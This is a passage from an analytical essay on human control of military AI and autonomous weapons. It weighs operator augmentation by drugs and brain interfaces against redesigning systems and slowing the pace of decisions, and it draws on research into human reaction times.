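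Herr had also pointed to wargames, which people then played around conference tables because computers could not match their expertise. On 30 November 2026 a senior Air Force official said that AI would transform wargames too (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

The evidence from air combat is more mixed. AI beat an F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, according to the American Security Project. But in May 2024, when Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in an AI-controlled F-16 against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, the contest was roughly even, Defense One (2024) reported. Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* quotes Kendall as saying in July 2026 that AI was already as good as the best pilots at this kind of flying and would beat a tired or inexperienced one. He was apparently recalling the same flight, so his remark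 adds no new evidence.

That month the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16. A pilot on board monitored the agent and could take back control by flipping a switch. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said many hard questions remained about whether such agents would perform well and deserve trust in the confusion of real combat.

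Drone racing allows a cleaner comparison, since speed and control are nearly all that matters. *MonoRace*, a 2026 paper on the AI drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi, dates the first AI victory over champion-level pilots to 2022. That race took place in a laboratory, but in April 2025 the paper's drone, from the Dutch university TU Delft, beat three former world champions outside the laboratory, at speeds of up to 95.8 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 Minchan Kim, the human world champion, beat another team's AI drone by five races to four. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the AI drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and could not recover.

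Recovering from a mishap is the kind of ability Herr had in mind, but one clipped gate is weak evidence of a lasting human advantage. By May 2026 another team was reporting superhuman performance in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The team even delayed the drones' start by 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reaction times. But they also gave the drones a great deal of help, with 42 cameras around the arena that tracked the drones' positions.

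Herr noticed that people who expected great things of autonomous weapons often expected the same of cyber weapons. If cyber weapons are that good, an enemy can use them to turn an autonomous force into a liability, and a person on the spot may be the one who realises that something is wrong. This argument has become stronger with time, as models such as Mythos make the danger more serious. But the person on the spot would depend less on fast reactions than on independent information and a willingness to doubt the screen, as Petrov did in 1983.

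Herr's reply therefore does more to defend the operator's job than to justify augmenting the operator's body. The striking gains so far have come from software. An Air Force captain said his team completed five or six tasks an hour with AI tools, up from one before, in a May 2026 experiment that followed the DASH series, according to 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. This is one participant's estimate, but a stimulant or brain implant would have to add something worthwhile beyond what the software already provides.

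### What would be left for people to do

Even if machines became better than people at every military task, someone would still have to define "better". Kendall thinks that AI should take over once it does "a better job of deciding who to kill", provided that the force can be confident of this. Judging that requires someone to have already decided how much risk to civilians is acceptable for a given military gain, whether capture is preferable to killing, and what the war is for. The planning tools in Las Vegas, for example, followed a statement of the commander's intent included in their briefing.

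The right to set a country's aims does not rest on skill alone. Citizens keep the vote even if experts would choose more wisely, because citizens have to live with the result and can remove those who govern them badly. Software cannot resign, stand trial or lose an election, though it might give good advice on these questions too, and might even predict better than a minister which choices the public would later regret.

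Someone must also answer for what the machines do. In one wargame that Herr describes, a participant asked who would be responsible if an autonomous system accidentally killed a civilian: the commander, the manufacturer or the programmer. According to the Cipher Brief article, when operators cannot verify a machine's decisions, responsibility moves towards the people who built and tested the system, the commanders who set its authority and the policymakers who approved it. It would be unfair to blame only the operator for a decision that others had, in effect, already made.

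Very little of the work of controlling a weapon has to happen at machine speed. A government can take weeks to decide what a system may attack, where, for how long and at what risk to civilians. Engineers can test the system against those limits before anyone deploys it, and investigators can examine its records afterwards. In Allen and Husain's story, the captain can release the swarm in seconds because he already has wide authority to engage attackers. Whoever gave him that authority made the more important decision, and did not have to make it quickly.

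A ceasefire, a surrender or a sign that the war is about to spread may, however, require new aims in the middle of a battle, and machines that go on fighting under the old ones could do great harm while leaders confer. No plausible augmentation would let a cabinet deliberate in milliseconds, but a system whose permission to attack expires unless someone renews it would at least stop attacking while they talked.

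## The case for changing the machine and the pace instead

One way to change the machine is to make its permission to attack expire unless someone renews it, so that people can think at their own speed. Advocates of redesign would approach the whole problem this way, because they think control depends on the designers, the rules, the commander and the crew as well as the software.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, though the Navy's first investigation had blamed the crew. In the backup mode the crew was using, another station could take over the steering without the helm's agreement. The crew transferred control by accident and became confused about who had it,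 and faster reactions would have done little to clear up that confusion.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, cites the accident as a reason to stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop. DiNapoli calls control meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" what the system does. People can exercise it by designing and testing the system, by operating it, or by overseeing it and correcting its behaviour. The less they do at one stage, the more they must do at another. For example, they may have to supervise a system more closely if they did little to design or test it.

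DiNapoli also disputes the claim that machines are too fast for people to control, arguing that a commander can direct a machine without repeating its analysis, just as a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a conductor hears a wrong note immediately, while an operator may never learn that a target was wrong.

### Deciding before launch

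The most direct way to gain time is to make the decision earlier. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch advisory councils AIV and CAVV, places the crucial human decisions before deployment. The Dutch government described this as control in the "wider loop", in which people choose what kinds of target the weapon may attack and decide to use it, though they may be unable to stop it after launch.

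In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) turns the idea into a procedure for US forces. Operators would need a certificate to use autonomous weapons, and orders would state which commander may release the weapons. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, the area of attack, permitted targets and how long the weapon may run without human contact. For example, a mission might allow a weapon to attack only tracked or armoured vehicles, which are harder to confuse with civilian traffic. Staff would also investigate any unintended attack and share the lessons.

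These limits matter because they reduce the number of harmless objects a weapon meets that its software could mistake for a target. As a simple model, suppose that *k* such objects appear per square kilometre per hour. A weapon searching an area *A* for *T* hours then meets about *k* × *A* × *T* of them. If *k* is 0.01, it meets an average of 0.1 when searching ten square kilometres for one hour, and three when searching fifty for six hours. Stricter target types reduce *k*, and the other limits reduce *A* and *T*.

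The US military successfully tested the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that would loiter and hunt for ground vehicles, but never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the mission grew.

Deveraux goes further and says that humans are always in control of such weapons, because people design the weapons, give them missions and choose where to use them. That makes human control true by definition, so no weapon could lack it. DiNapoli's test is more useful because a system can fail it, for instance if its developers do not understand how it produces its output.

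### When a captain switches to automatic

Point defence, the close protection of a ship against incoming missiles, is the clearest case of people controlling a weapon through decisions made in advance. The U.S. Navy says its Aegis combat system compresses the steps from detection to engagement into seconds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the system's modes. In manual identification, sailors judge each radar contact by its position, speed and signals. In a more automated mode, Aegis identifies threats and notifies the crew, who decide whether to engage. In Auto-Special mode, it fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless someone halts it.

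The British and German planners' missile leaves twenty seconds between detection and impact. If the ship's interceptor needs ten of those to launch and reach the missile, the crew have ten to identify it and approve the shot. If they need fifteen, the missile hits. An augmentation that cut their time by a third would just save the ship, but not if the radar detected the missile a second later. A captain who expects such an attack will therefore use automatic mode, and the crew's only task during the attack will be to stop a mistaken shot.

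If *c* harmless aircraft an hour meet the firing criteria, automatic mode stays on for *T* hours, and the crew stop a share *v* of the mistaken shots, the expected number still fired is *c* × *T* × (1 − *v*). With *c* at 0.02, ten hours in automatic mode and one mistaken shot in ten stopped, that is 0.18. Augmentation that doubled the share the crew stop would lower this only to 0.16. Halving the time in automatic mode would lower it to 0.09, as would criteria that excluded half the harmless aircraft.

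If the captain switches the system on too late, the ship could be lost. The captain has to weigh the chance of a missile too fast for manual control, and the deaths it would cause, against the chance of shooting down an airliner. Nearly everything relevant to that judgement is available in the minutes or hours before an attack: intelligence warnings, the positions of friendly aircraft, civilian flight routes, and which directions and speeds should count as hostile. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that someone who is merely on the loop could pause, question and stop an active system as Petrov did.

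Redesign weakens the case for speeding up operators' reactions more than the case for improving their judgement, because the crew's state of mind still matters. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. Their problem was stress more than slow reactions. An augmentation that kept people calm or rested might have helped, and it might also help a tired captain decide when to switch modes.

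Accepting automatic ship defence also does not commit anyone to accepting automatic attack. In Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military robotics, compares an unsupervised weapon that hunts for targets to an Aegis ship whose crew have set it to Auto-Special, turned it towards enemy territory and abandoned it. A crew still on board can prevent a second mistake even if they miss the first.

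### Matching autonomy to urgency and gravity

Most military decisions allow more time than missile defence, so one fixed level of autonomy would suit few of them. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published in two parts by the US National Defense University, proposes adjusting the level to the mission. The first part describes how people gradually lose control as a system takes over more of the work. They move from deciding to supervising, and then to designing the system and authorising it in advance. They also question it less as it proves fast and consistent. If the same data systems that recommended a strike also assess its effects, the force may mistake agreement within its own software for success on the ground.

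In the second part, Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy, with a risk and a remedy for each.

| Level | System's work | Person's role | Main risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and recommends | Decides | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and validate outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decides with the system's help | Options narrow too early | Question the assumptions and logic |
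| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and intervenes | Passive monitoring | Set intervention points and enforce reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Designs and authorises in advance | Responsibility spreads too widely | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself | Absent when the system acts | Escalation and unclear responsibility | Validate before use and set limits in doctrine |

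The proposal for Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm) rests on the claim that danger grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. It includes mandatory human checkpoints when a situation reaches defined escalation thresholds, outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs for later audit. High-risk missions get more human involvement, while urgent ones may use more autonomy with safeguards.

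The proposal is sensible but unfinished. Annett and Giordano report no trial of it and do not say where the thresholds should lie. Their two rules also conflict when an action is both grave and urgent, such as a strike on a mobile missile launcher that has stopped beside a hospital. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) always required immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and engaging targets, whereas the later version leaves more room for speed. One way to settle the conflict between the rules would be to follow the one for grave actions unless delay would expose people to an attack already under way. Missile defence could then remain automatic, but the strike on the launcher would have to wait for a human decision.

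They also read US policy as requiring human involvement in every engagement, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy has no human-in-the-loop requirement.

### Designing the operator's job

Checkpoints help only if the people at them can do something useful. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, above all from automation bias. Requiring human control everywhere can increase these risks by adding to the mental load of people already under stress.

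Kahn's best example is the F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and the pilot's manual says to stay "out of the loop" while watching closely. A pilot who grabs the stick makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible without directly controlling the aircraft. But a launch has a known goal, and engineers can test it thousands of times. It is much less clear how to decide whether men with rifles are fighters or farmers guarding livestock, so the example best supports automation where the right action is already known.

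Kahn proposes shaping the conditions in which people and machines work, through testing, doctrine and training, because "we cannot change the human condition", a premise that supporters of augmentation dispute. Kahn does not discuss drugs or implants, but there is evidence that organisation matters a great deal. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Navy's Aegis with the US Army's Patriot, an air-defence system that works in much the same way. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said training relied on rote drills. In 2003 Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of the incidents a person had approved the mistaken engagement. The Navy gives more weight to human judgement and has several qualified sailors help identify an air contact, though this arrangement can also fail, as it did on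 the *Vincennes*.

A larger crew can divide a queue of decisions and also lets one person check another's work. A second reviewer helps only if they can notice what the first one missed. If each misses one bad recommendation in five, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in twenty-five. But if they see the same filtered evidence on the same screen, they may miss exactly the same ones, and the second review adds nothing. A force could give the second person different sources, or ask them to look for reasons not to strike before showing them the machine's answer.

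A forced pause makes time for this work. The software could block approval until the operator has opened the evidence or a fixed number of seconds has passed. Such delays deliberately restore some of the friction that AI removes. But operators can just wait for the button to unlock, so they should be given something to check during the pause.

That depends on the interface. For a proposed strike on a building, a useful screen would show how old the latest image is, which sources disagree and how often the software has been wrong in similar cases. Too much information can hinder an operator, however. Kahn and colleagues recount that when Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots received so many alerts that they struggled to recognise what was happening. Deveraux doubts that the outputs of machine-learning systems can always be explained and expects policy to rely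 more on audits after the event. Such audits come too late to prevent the first mistake, though they may prevent a repeat.

### AI as the augmentation

Some advocates of redesign think operators already have the augmentation they need. Kahn sees AI as a way to make messy data usable and reduce mental load, leaving people more time for larger questions such as whether an attack is lawful. AI continues a long development in which mechanical bombsights calculated when to release a bomb and satellite guidance later let crews enter coordinates instead. An assistant that summarises an hour of drone video in a minute saves an operator far more time than quicker reflexes could.

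In June 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also argued that AI augments soldiers rather than replacing them. It proposed using AI mainly in training. Soldiers who have practised on dozens of AI-generated variations of a crisis should recognise a real one sooner, which would improve both speed and judgement without drugs.

However, its opening example points to a difficulty. Roman legionaries carried about 45 kilograms, and American soldiers carry about the same today, because armies responded to lighter equipment by giving each person more to do. Commanders could treat mental load the same way. If AI halves the time an operator needs to check a target, they can give the operator twice the time needed for each target or send twice as many targets. Only the first choice improves control, so a force that wants better control has to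 cap the number of targets.

Filtering also risks letting the machine in effect make the choice, a concern raised in the British teaming note. An assistant that saves time this way can weaken the operator's independent judgement unless the operator can easily access the information it left out.

### Stale decisions, costly pauses and limits on speed

The main objection to deciding early is that the scene may change. A convoy that was purely military at launch may have refugees among its vehicles an hour later. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which DiNapoli quotes, doubts that human control during development and deployment can make up for having little or no control while a weapon selects and attacks targets. The green party GroenLinks argued in the Dutch House of Representatives that the government was wrong to settle for control in the wider loop.

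Advocates reply that circumstances have less room to change when permission to use a weapon covers only a short time, a small area and fixed military targets. According to Deveraux, US policy also requires a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to get new instructions, return to base or destroy itself. These arguments are good for a brief strike on an air-defence radar but weaker for some of Deveraux's own scenarios. In those, operators may stop supervising defensive drones when their unit comes under attack, or let weapons run alone when communications fail, and the battlefield is likely to change quickly at those moments.

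Pausing can also cause harm. A missile launcher may drive away while a second reviewer studies the picture, then fire on a town. Annett and Giordano accept that human review causes delay, but argue that it allows people to judge proportionality and harm to civilians, which they say no current algorithm can do. Their argument justifies a pause only when the review is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. A building will usually still be there in an hour, so waiting does little harm. Whether to pause before striking the launcher depends on how soon it might fire and how doubtful the identification is.

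Some proposals would limit the pace of the whole force. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that pursuing speed has made forces fragile, because a single cyberattack could corrupt many connected machines. It recommends slowing the deployment of AI that displaces human skill, keeping older stand-alone equipment and training people to fight without networks, though it accepts automation where speed is critical. Rivals could also agree on limits, such as a minimum delay between a machine's proposal and the strike, a maximum number of attacks per human approval, or a ban, except for local defence, on weapons too fast to supervise.

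Such limits would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count tanks and battleships, but a few programmers in an ordinary office could remove a delay from a weapon's software. The same drone could operate within the limit during an inspection and exceed it in war. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* notes that the United States and China have little trust or transparency and no binding agreement on military AI. It calls for verification and incident reporting, but does not explain how an inspector would check a weapon's speed.

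States can still adopt some limits for their own benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying systems before the military awards a contract, which would let officials and Congress see where a system is likely to fail. DiNapoli adds that if fear of losing an advantage ruled out restraint, it would also have ruled out the ban on chemical weapons. But inspectors can find and destroy chemical stockpiles, while a limit written in software leaves them little to find. Limits on where and for how long weapons may operate are easier to check than limits on how fast they decide. Tamper-resistant logs could help investigators establish after a strike whether the weapon had waited for approval, but only if its owner handed them over.

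## The case that augmentation would erode moral agency

If rivals will not agree to slow their weapons, an air force could try to speed up its pilots instead. Moral critics think this might work but still defeat the purpose of human control, because the technology that makes pilots faster could also weaken their independent judgement.

Enemark, of the University of Southampton, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He sees problems both in giving up human control and in slowing the AI, which could give the enemy the advantage. He therefore examines a third option, improving the human, using the case of a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones through a brain–computer interface.

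### A pilot with five drones

Several air forces plan to fly armed, AI-enabled drones alongside crewed jets, a concept they call the Loyal Wingman. Frank Kendall, as secretary of the US Air Force, envisaged up to five drones for each jet. The pilot would direct the drones rather than steer them, much as a quarterback calls the plays in American football. Because the pilot is nearby, the signals are harder to jam and arrive slightly sooner than those relayed between continents by satellite. If a civilian walks into the target area, those extra seconds may be enough to divert the missile.

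But the pilot is also flying a jet in combat. If a drone's AI mistakes an airliner for an enemy aircraft and lists it as a target, the pilot may miss the error in the rush. A pilot who cannot keep up may simply accept the list, which Enemark regards as forced and therefore false trust. He doubts that drugs would solve this, because they take time to act and the task needs much more than alertness. He accepts that a brain interface could let pilots intervene sooner and spare civilians, since a signal in the brain comes before the movement of a hand. He still opposes the interface because of what might happen to a captured pilot and to any pilot's moral agency.

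### The captured pilot

A captured and disarmed soldier is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and the enemy may no longer attack them. Captors can take a prisoner's rifle, but they can't easily take a drone pilot's implant. If the implant still connects to a nearby drone, the pilot might be able to order a strike just by thinking, so the captors could reasonably see the pilot as still armed. On Enemark's account, they would still be morally permitted to kill the pilot, or might cut the implant out by force. Captors who can't tell which pilots have implants might kill them all on suspicion.

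This argument does not apply to a headset. In *Cyborg Soldiers*, Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) point out that a removable skullcap creates far fewer legal difficulties than an implant. But headsets currently work less well because the skull weakens the brain's electrical signals.

Even for implants, the weakest part of the argument is its assumption that captors cannot block the signal. Amanda McAllister, on whom Enemark relies, had argued that captors could not believe such a pilot's surrender unless the implant had a visible off switch. Delbrassine (2021) replies in *A Cyborg Soldier Is a Soldier Like Any Other* that captors need only block the radio link, for example with a special helmet, and the pilot becomes an ordinary prisoner. Enemark himself limits the argument to cases where no jamming signal is strong enough to block the link.

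Blocking the link may sometimes cause harm. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine a system in which corrupting the data could cause permanent brain damage to any user nearby. Captors also have to know that a link exists before they can block it. Delbrassine concedes this and notes that states may hide which of their soldiers have implants. An air force could cut the link automatically when a pilot ejects, but the captors would have to trust its claim that it had done so.

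The law already forbids captors from mutilating prisoners of war or experimenting on them medically against their interest (BioEdge, 2026). Shereshevsky argues in *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?* that a prisoner's enhancements may justify better treatment, such as special medical care, but never harsher treatment. These protections help only if the captors accept that the pilot is a prisoner, and frightened captors might deny it.

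### When the machine's advice feels like the pilot's own thought

Enemark's other argument applies to headsets as well as implants:

1. A pilot controls a drone's weapons only if they can judge its proposals independently and override them.
2. A two-way interface would send the AI's output straight into the brain, so the pilot would no longer read it from a screen.
3. Without that step, the pilot may stop experiencing the output as outside advice and feel "at one" with the AI.
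4. To someone in that state, the idea of overriding the AI makes no sense.
5. The pilot then has no independent influence over the weapon, which is no longer under meaningful human control.

The third premise is the weakest. Enemark presents this "cognitive convergence" as a possibility and cites no experiment in which it happened. The British and German planners did not expect such two-way interfaces before 2050, so there is little experience to draw on. A pilot who hears a colleague through an earpiece doesn't mistake the voice for their own thoughts, and engineers might be able to make a machine's messages feel equally distinct. But in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) warn that some machine inputs may be subconscious. Operators might then be unable to tell these inputs from their own thoughts,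 and investigators would struggle to say who was responsible for an attack.

The benefit and the harm that Enemark describes also come from different parts of the device. The pilot intervenes sooner because the interface reads commands from the brain, while convergence happens because it also writes the AI's output into the brain. An interface that only read commands, used with an ordinary screen, would keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm. But it would save only the time it takes to move a hand, since the pilot would still have to look at the screen, understand it and decide. Saving more time would require writing the AI's output into the brain, which is what worries Enemark. Mantellassi and Madziwa add that faster exchange between people and AI may itself leave less time for human thought and give the algorithm more influence.

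Enemark argues that people connected to AI through brain interfaces may end up following it. He is answering a 2020 RAND study that expected these interfaces to become perhaps "the only way" for people to stay involved in wartime decisions and keep pace with machines. He borrows an image from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare a soldier led by AI in this way to a minotaur, a human body under a non-human head. A pilot using a screen could also end up following the AI if it is usually right and there is no time to check, but a pilot with a brain interface might not notice.

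### A device that corrects its user

An interface could influence a decision without sending any information about targets. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski, a security scholar at Jagiellonian University in Krakow, is concerned with closed-loop devices. These repeatedly record brain activity, use AI to detect a state such as anxiety or overload, and stimulate the brain to correct it. Doctors already use such implants to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. One psychiatrist likened them to an electric bicycle that helps when the rider struggles. Kamienski objects that a cyclist can feel the motor, whereas this device works below awareness.

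He compares the effect to autocorrect, which fixes typing errors but sometimes changes the meaning before the writer notices. He thinks the device could not give soldiers new goals, but they might not understand why they made their decisions. Agreeing to use it would not solve this, because nobody can follow its influence from moment to moment. Users might also feel estranged from their own actions. Some patients with deep-brain stimulation have said they felt like a machine or an "electric doll".

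Kamienski's deeper worry is that the device would make operators reason more like the algorithm. AI finds patterns in past data and favours what is statistically likely. People often form a new explanation from a few odd details, which matters in war because the enemy tries to do what nobody has seen before. Suppose an operator feels uneasy about a target without yet knowing why. A device tuned for quick, steady performance could treat the unease as stress and reduce it. That would remove the operator's reason to look again, even though the device never recommended the strike.

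The evidence that augmentation would erode moral agency is indirect. Kamienski cites research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 percent of the time. These participants used AI as an outside adviser, so the research shows that people can surrender their judgement without a brain–computer interface, but not whether an interface would make this worse. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) reports that the United States and China are already field-testing such interfaces. The current American projects that Kamienski describes, such as headphones that track attention for the US Air Force, monitor the brain but do not yet alter it.

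### The freedom not to fire

Human agency might matter even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and still find a strong reason to object to them. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to, so a human can spare someone the law would let them kill.

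Shany and Shereshevsky's main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not shoot, partly because the man looked like a fellow creature and not like a "Fascist". An autonomous weapon would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, even when someone makes it on a whim, because it means that nobody's death is settled in advance. They don't rest their case on compassion, since soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. They add that weapons that always use as much force as the law allows could make war far more destructive. They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering might outweigh these concerns.

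Shany and Shereshevsky's work on operators who defer to AI recommendations suggests that the argument does not protect an operator when a drug or device has dulled their fear, doubt or pity. They look for a "formal ability to choose", however strong the pressures on it. Soldiers act under fear, orders and pressure from comrades, and courts still hold them responsible. An operator who tends to trust the machine can still reject its advice, and by the same reasoning an operator on a drug that dulls pity can still decline to fire.

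That seems too hasty. Such a drug would have left Orwell formally free to choose, but he would probably have fired. The point about destructiveness applies more easily to altered operators, because it depends on how much of the permitted force an army uses. Suppose operators spare one lawful target in fifty, and a drug reduces that to one in a thousand. Every operator would still have a choice, but the army would behave almost like the autonomous weapons that Shany and Shereshevsky oppose.

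Their appeal to criminal responsibility is also weaker for altered operators. In *Responsibility for violation of International Law by Human Enhanced Soldiers*, Shereshevsky describes a separate project on how technologies that affect soldiers' emotions and decisions might change a soldier's guilt, and how courts should divide responsibility between soldier and commander. If those questions are still open, convictions of ordinary soldiers cannot show that altered soldiers have enough agency.

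The effect on moral agency depends largely on which feeling the drug or device dampens. Less fear might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, but less doubt might have stopped Petrov from questioning his screen. Pity can lead an operator to spare even a correctly identified target. An augmentation could strengthen agency if it reduced panic without reducing doubt or pity, but it would have to be very selective.

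### How much agency is there to lose?

Operators in combat rarely have their agency intact. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that biases, negative emotions and physical limits profoundly distort soldiers' decisions, and that critics have not shown how to correct this. The essay defends autonomous weapons, so its point supports replacing soldiers at least as much as improving them, but it also weakens the idea that an unaltered brain is a neutral starting point. Armies also deliberately change people by training them to act under fire before they have time to reflect. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Soldier Enhancement* suggests that soldiers who can stay alert for longer may make better ethical judgements because they are less tired.

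Altering an operator's brain does not always reduce their agency, but a closed-loop device differs from training. Soldiers can remember their training, argue about it and sometimes resist it, whereas they may not know what the device is doing, and someone else may control its settings. Fatigue can also go unnoticed, but a device, unlike fatigue, could be designed to make an operator agree with a machine.

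Supporters can also say that an operator who is too slow to intervene has no agency worth protecting. Suppose an operator has time to act on a share *q* of wrongful attacks, and would recognise and stop a share *a* of those. The operator then stops *q* × *a* of all wrongful attacks. If *q* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.8, an unaugmented operator stops 8 percent. An interface that raised *q* to 0.6 but cut *a* to 0.3 would increase that to 18 percent. With *q* at 0.6, the operator would do worse than before only if *a* fell below about 0.13. On these invented figures, an interface could remove most of an operator's independence and still save lives. The calculation leaves out whether anyone can be held responsible for the attacks that go ahead, and the lawful targets whom an unaltered operator would have spared.

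Enemark would not accept that these are the only options. He concludes that states should require AI-enabled drones to be controllable without this kind of augmentation. On this view, if a pilot is too slow to supervise five drones, the air force should fly fewer of them or give them less freedom to attack. But an enemy who accepts no such limit may then act faster, which is the same objection he raised to slowing the AI.

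## How much time a human decision needs and gets

The four positions differ first on whether a human operator can decide in time. Supporters of augmentation think a quicker operator could still keep up with the machines, while sceptics think the gap is already too wide. Both can point to real cases, because a human decision can take from a fifth of a second to many minutes, and the time a weapon leaves for it varies even more.

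### Reflexes and simple choices

The quickest decisions leave almost nothing to decide, because the person waits for one signal and makes one response. Psychologists call the delay between the two simple reaction time. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults, who clicked a mouse as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for delays in the equipment. Age made little difference, with people aged 18 to 24 averaging 218 milliseconds and those aged 59 to 65 averaging 239.

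An augmentation has little to work with here. Even if it cut the reaction time by 30 percent, it would save about 0.07 seconds.

In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), the same team gave nearly the same people a harder task. Participants had to press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. This took 550 milliseconds on average, more than twice as long as the easier task, and they pressed the wrong button about 6.5 percent of the time. They were about 50 milliseconds slower to reject a letter that shared the target's colour than one that shared neither its colour nor its shape. Telling a military lorry from a civilian one on a blurred image is a much harder problem of the same kind.

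Choices also take longer when there are more options. Hick's law, named after the British psychologist William Edmund Hick, describes the relationship:

*T* = *T*₀ + *b* × log₂ *N*

*N* is the number of equally likely options, *T*₀ is the part of the reaction time that does not depend on *N*, and *b* is the time added each time *N* doubles. Hick's original version used *N* + 1 instead of *N* and left out *T*₀, but *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* describes the later form as more plausible, because seeing a signal and moving a hand take time no matter how few options there are.

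The value of *b* depends heavily on the controls. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* describes a small pilot experiment in which people reached for one of several buttons when a light came on. Each doubling of the number of options added 31 milliseconds when they had to press the button that the light indicated, and 68 when they had to press the one opposite. If *T*₀ is 300 milliseconds in both cases, choosing among eight options (log₂ *N* = 3) takes 300 + 3 × 31 = 393 milliseconds with the natural layout and 504 with the awkward one. A better layout would thus save 22 percent of the time without any change to the operator.

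Practice can shrink the effect further. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which well-trained people responded equally fast regardless of how many options they had, so the number of buttons matters little for an experienced crew. Hick's law also assumes that people already know the right response to each signal, but most of the work in a targeting decision is finding out what the signal means.

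### Two decisions at once

Operators rarely get one signal at a time. When a second signal arrives before a person has dealt with the first, the second response comes late, a delay known as the psychological refractory period. In *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026) showed 44 people two characters, one after the other, and asked them to classify each letter as a vowel or a consonant and each digit as odd or even. Participants took 849 milliseconds to respond to the second character when it appeared two seconds after the first, but 1,425 milliseconds when it appeared only 50 milliseconds after.

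The usual explanation for most of those extra 576 milliseconds is that the brain cannot choose two responses at once, so the second choice has to wait. Some psychologists think instead that both choices proceed together but more slowly, which has much the same practical result. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* calls the bottleneck "virtually invincible". Switching from one kind of task to the other slowed participants by a further 118 milliseconds and raised their error rate from 5.5 to 8.5 percent. Researchers have tried to reduce such delays and errors with brain stimulation, but *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* (Nadler, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results.

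Longer decisions also queue, so the delay can grow well beyond half a second. If three radar contacts appear together and each needs 20 seconds of thought, the operator will not start on the third for 40 seconds. An augmentation or a second operator would make the queue move faster, though the second operator could also make only one decision at a time.

An operator who has only been monitoring an automated system must also work out what is going on. The 118 milliseconds in the laboratory are a bare minimum for this, since the participants knew both tasks and could see everything they needed. Real emergencies are much less orderly. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a little over four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the crash, which was not enough time for them to work out what was happening.

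Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs 15 seconds to catch up on what is happening and another 20 to decide what to do. A drug that cut only the decision time by 30 percent would reduce the total from 35 seconds to 29, or by 17 percent. Something that kept the operator following events throughout the watch might save more, because it could remove most of the first 15 seconds.

### Ten bits per second

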